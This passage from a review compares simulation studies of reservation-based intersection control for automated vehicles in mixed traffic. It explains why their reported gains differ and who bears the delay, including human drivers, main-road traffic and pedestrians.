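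*Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) tested automated vehicles that learn to drive in a simulator, varying their share of traffic from zero to 100% in steps of 25%. Full automation increased efficiency, but the gains were limited at intermediate shares, which the paper attributes to the variable behaviour of the remaining human drivers.

### The mixed-traffic studies side by side

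The next table brings together the main results for traffic that includes human drivers. Demand is per entry lane and hour unless stated otherwise.

| Study | Automated share | Baseline | Demand | Assumptions about human drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresner and Stone, single-lane light pattern | Above 90% | Ordinary signal | Light to heavy | Obey the lights, stop on yellow if they can | Average delay falls sharply, human drivers wait longer in light traffic |
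| Sharon and Stone, Hybrid AIM | 50% | Fixed-time signal, no automated vehicles | 600 | Obey the lights, no lane changes near the junction | Throughput up 4.4% to 7.6% |
| Parks-Young and Sharon | 50% | Actuated signal with adjusted timings | About 180 | As in Hybrid AIM | Delay down 27% to 37% |
| *Blue Phase* | 70% | Green phases only, no reserved lanes | 10,000 for a network of 25 junctions | Use ordinary lanes only | Average trip about half as long, but longer than the baseline below a share of 50% |
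| Niroumand and colleagues, white phase with pedestrians | Various | Same control without the white phase | One junction | All have radios and follow the car in front | Delay down by up to 14.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues, priority queues | 50% | Actuated signal and Hybrid AIM | 250 to 400 | All have radios and screens, and obey | Travel time down 22% to 65% |
| Boyles and colleagues, reservations for every possible turn | About 80% | Signals with the same vehicles | 62,836 trips in downtown Austin | Any turn possible, 1 s reaction time | Break-even with signals |
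| Bailey, no scheduling | 100% | Same signal, human drivers | Saturated single lane | React in 0.8 s, or 1.6 s at a light | Throughput up 23% to 60% |

The results in the table cannot be ranked, because their differences come from the test conditions at least as much as from the designs. Zhong and colleagues noted in their 2020 survey that researchers had not agreed on a standard test for reservation systems and had tested few designs under a wide variety of conditions.

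### Why the studies disagree

Reservations can appear to reduce delay substantially when they are compared with a weak signal. At State Street in Utah, a signal that adjusted its timings to traffic but had no detectors for individual vehicles had an average delay of at least 39.5 seconds when every driver was human. Adding reservations, with 50% of vehicles automated, reduced the delay to 29.4 seconds. According to Parks-Young and Sharon, an actuated signal had a delay of 30.0 seconds with no automated vehicles. At that junction, detectors in the road reduced delay about as much as reservations did with half the cars automated. Boyles and colleagues recommend comparing reservations with adaptive signals but did not do so themselves.

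Right turns on red have a similar effect. They produced most of the early gains in Dresner and Stone's tests, but the Utah tests allowed everyone to make them, so the gain measured there comes only from crossings that a human driver could not legally make.

Tests with the same share of automated vehicles can also differ in whether the human-driven cars have radios. The cars have radios in Zhou and colleagues' test and in the white phase, but not in the Utah tests. Results that assume radios are weak evidence about a city where half the traffic is ordinary cars without them.

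Studies also differ in how busy their junctions are and in whether they report delay or throughput. Sharon and Stone's junction received more traffic than it could serve, so its queues kept growing. Under the flexible turning rule, when half the vehicles were automated, throughput rose by 4.4%, which slowed the growth of the queues by 28%.

When demand is below capacity, throughput cannot improve. Sekar and Nezamoddini found that throughput stayed between 55.6 and 56.25 vehicles per minute as the share of automated vehicles rose from zero to 100%, while overall performance improved up to a share of about 60%. They attribute the stable throughput to the junction working near capacity, but demand below capacity would produce the same pattern.

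The automated share at which the gain appears also depends on demand. Boyles and colleagues simulated a single junction with 1,500 vehicles per hour on each of four one-lane approaches. With reservations that allowed for every possible turn, average travel time fell steadily as the automated share rose to 60%. Above 70% it hardly changed, because the junction could already serve all the traffic, although its capacity would have kept rising. In the first table the queues never end, so the largest gains come at the highest shares.

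*Unconventional Arterial Intersection Designs under Connected and Automated Vehicle Environment* reports one comparison in which, above 750 vehicles per hour per lane, signal-free control with only automated vehicles reduced delay more than signals did but saved no more energy. Nearly all vehicles had to slow down or stop to create the gaps they needed.

### Who pays when average delay falls

Average delay can fall even when some or most vehicles wait longer. Suppose every vehicle waits 30 seconds at a signal, and a new controller cuts this to 5 seconds for automated vehicles but raises it to 32 for human-driven ones. If 20% of vehicles are automated, average delay falls by 11%, although the other 80% wait longer. If 95% are automated, human drivers could wait 60 seconds, twice as long as before, and average delay would still fall by 74%.

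Some designs in the table shift delay this way. Under Dresner and Stone's single-lane pattern and in *Blue Phase*, human drivers gained only when ordinary signals would have been overloaded. Hybrid AIM with common turning rules divides the gains more evenly, which protects human drivers but gives buyers little reason to choose an automated car.

Under strict alternation, replacing a human-driven car with an automated one shortens the two gaps around it by a total of 1.6 seconds. The automated car reaches the crossing 0.8 seconds earlier because the gap ahead is shorter, and every vehicle behind it arrives 1.6 seconds earlier. In a long queue, nearly all of the time saved therefore goes to people other than the owner, who pays for the equipment.

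First come, first served favours side streets, so traffic on the main road sometimes loses time. In a simulation of Lamar and 38th Street at full demand, Boyles and colleagues think this probably caused queues on the main road to reach back into neighbouring junctions. All the simulated vehicles were automated, so those that lost time did so because of the road they were on.

Most of the studies leave out pedestrians. At an ordinary signal, pedestrians can usually walk while the traffic beside them has a green light, and the 60-second signal in the example gives each road 26 seconds of green, just enough for the 24 seconds they need. Alternating reservations leave no such gap for crossing. If the manager stops both roads for 24 seconds every two minutes, capacity falls by a fifth. At an automated share of 50%, that takes it from 1,929 to 1,543 vehicles per hour, below the ordinary signal's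 1,642. The manager could keep one road moving while people cross the other, but that brings back a signal phase. Without one, throughput is higher but pedestrians have to wait.
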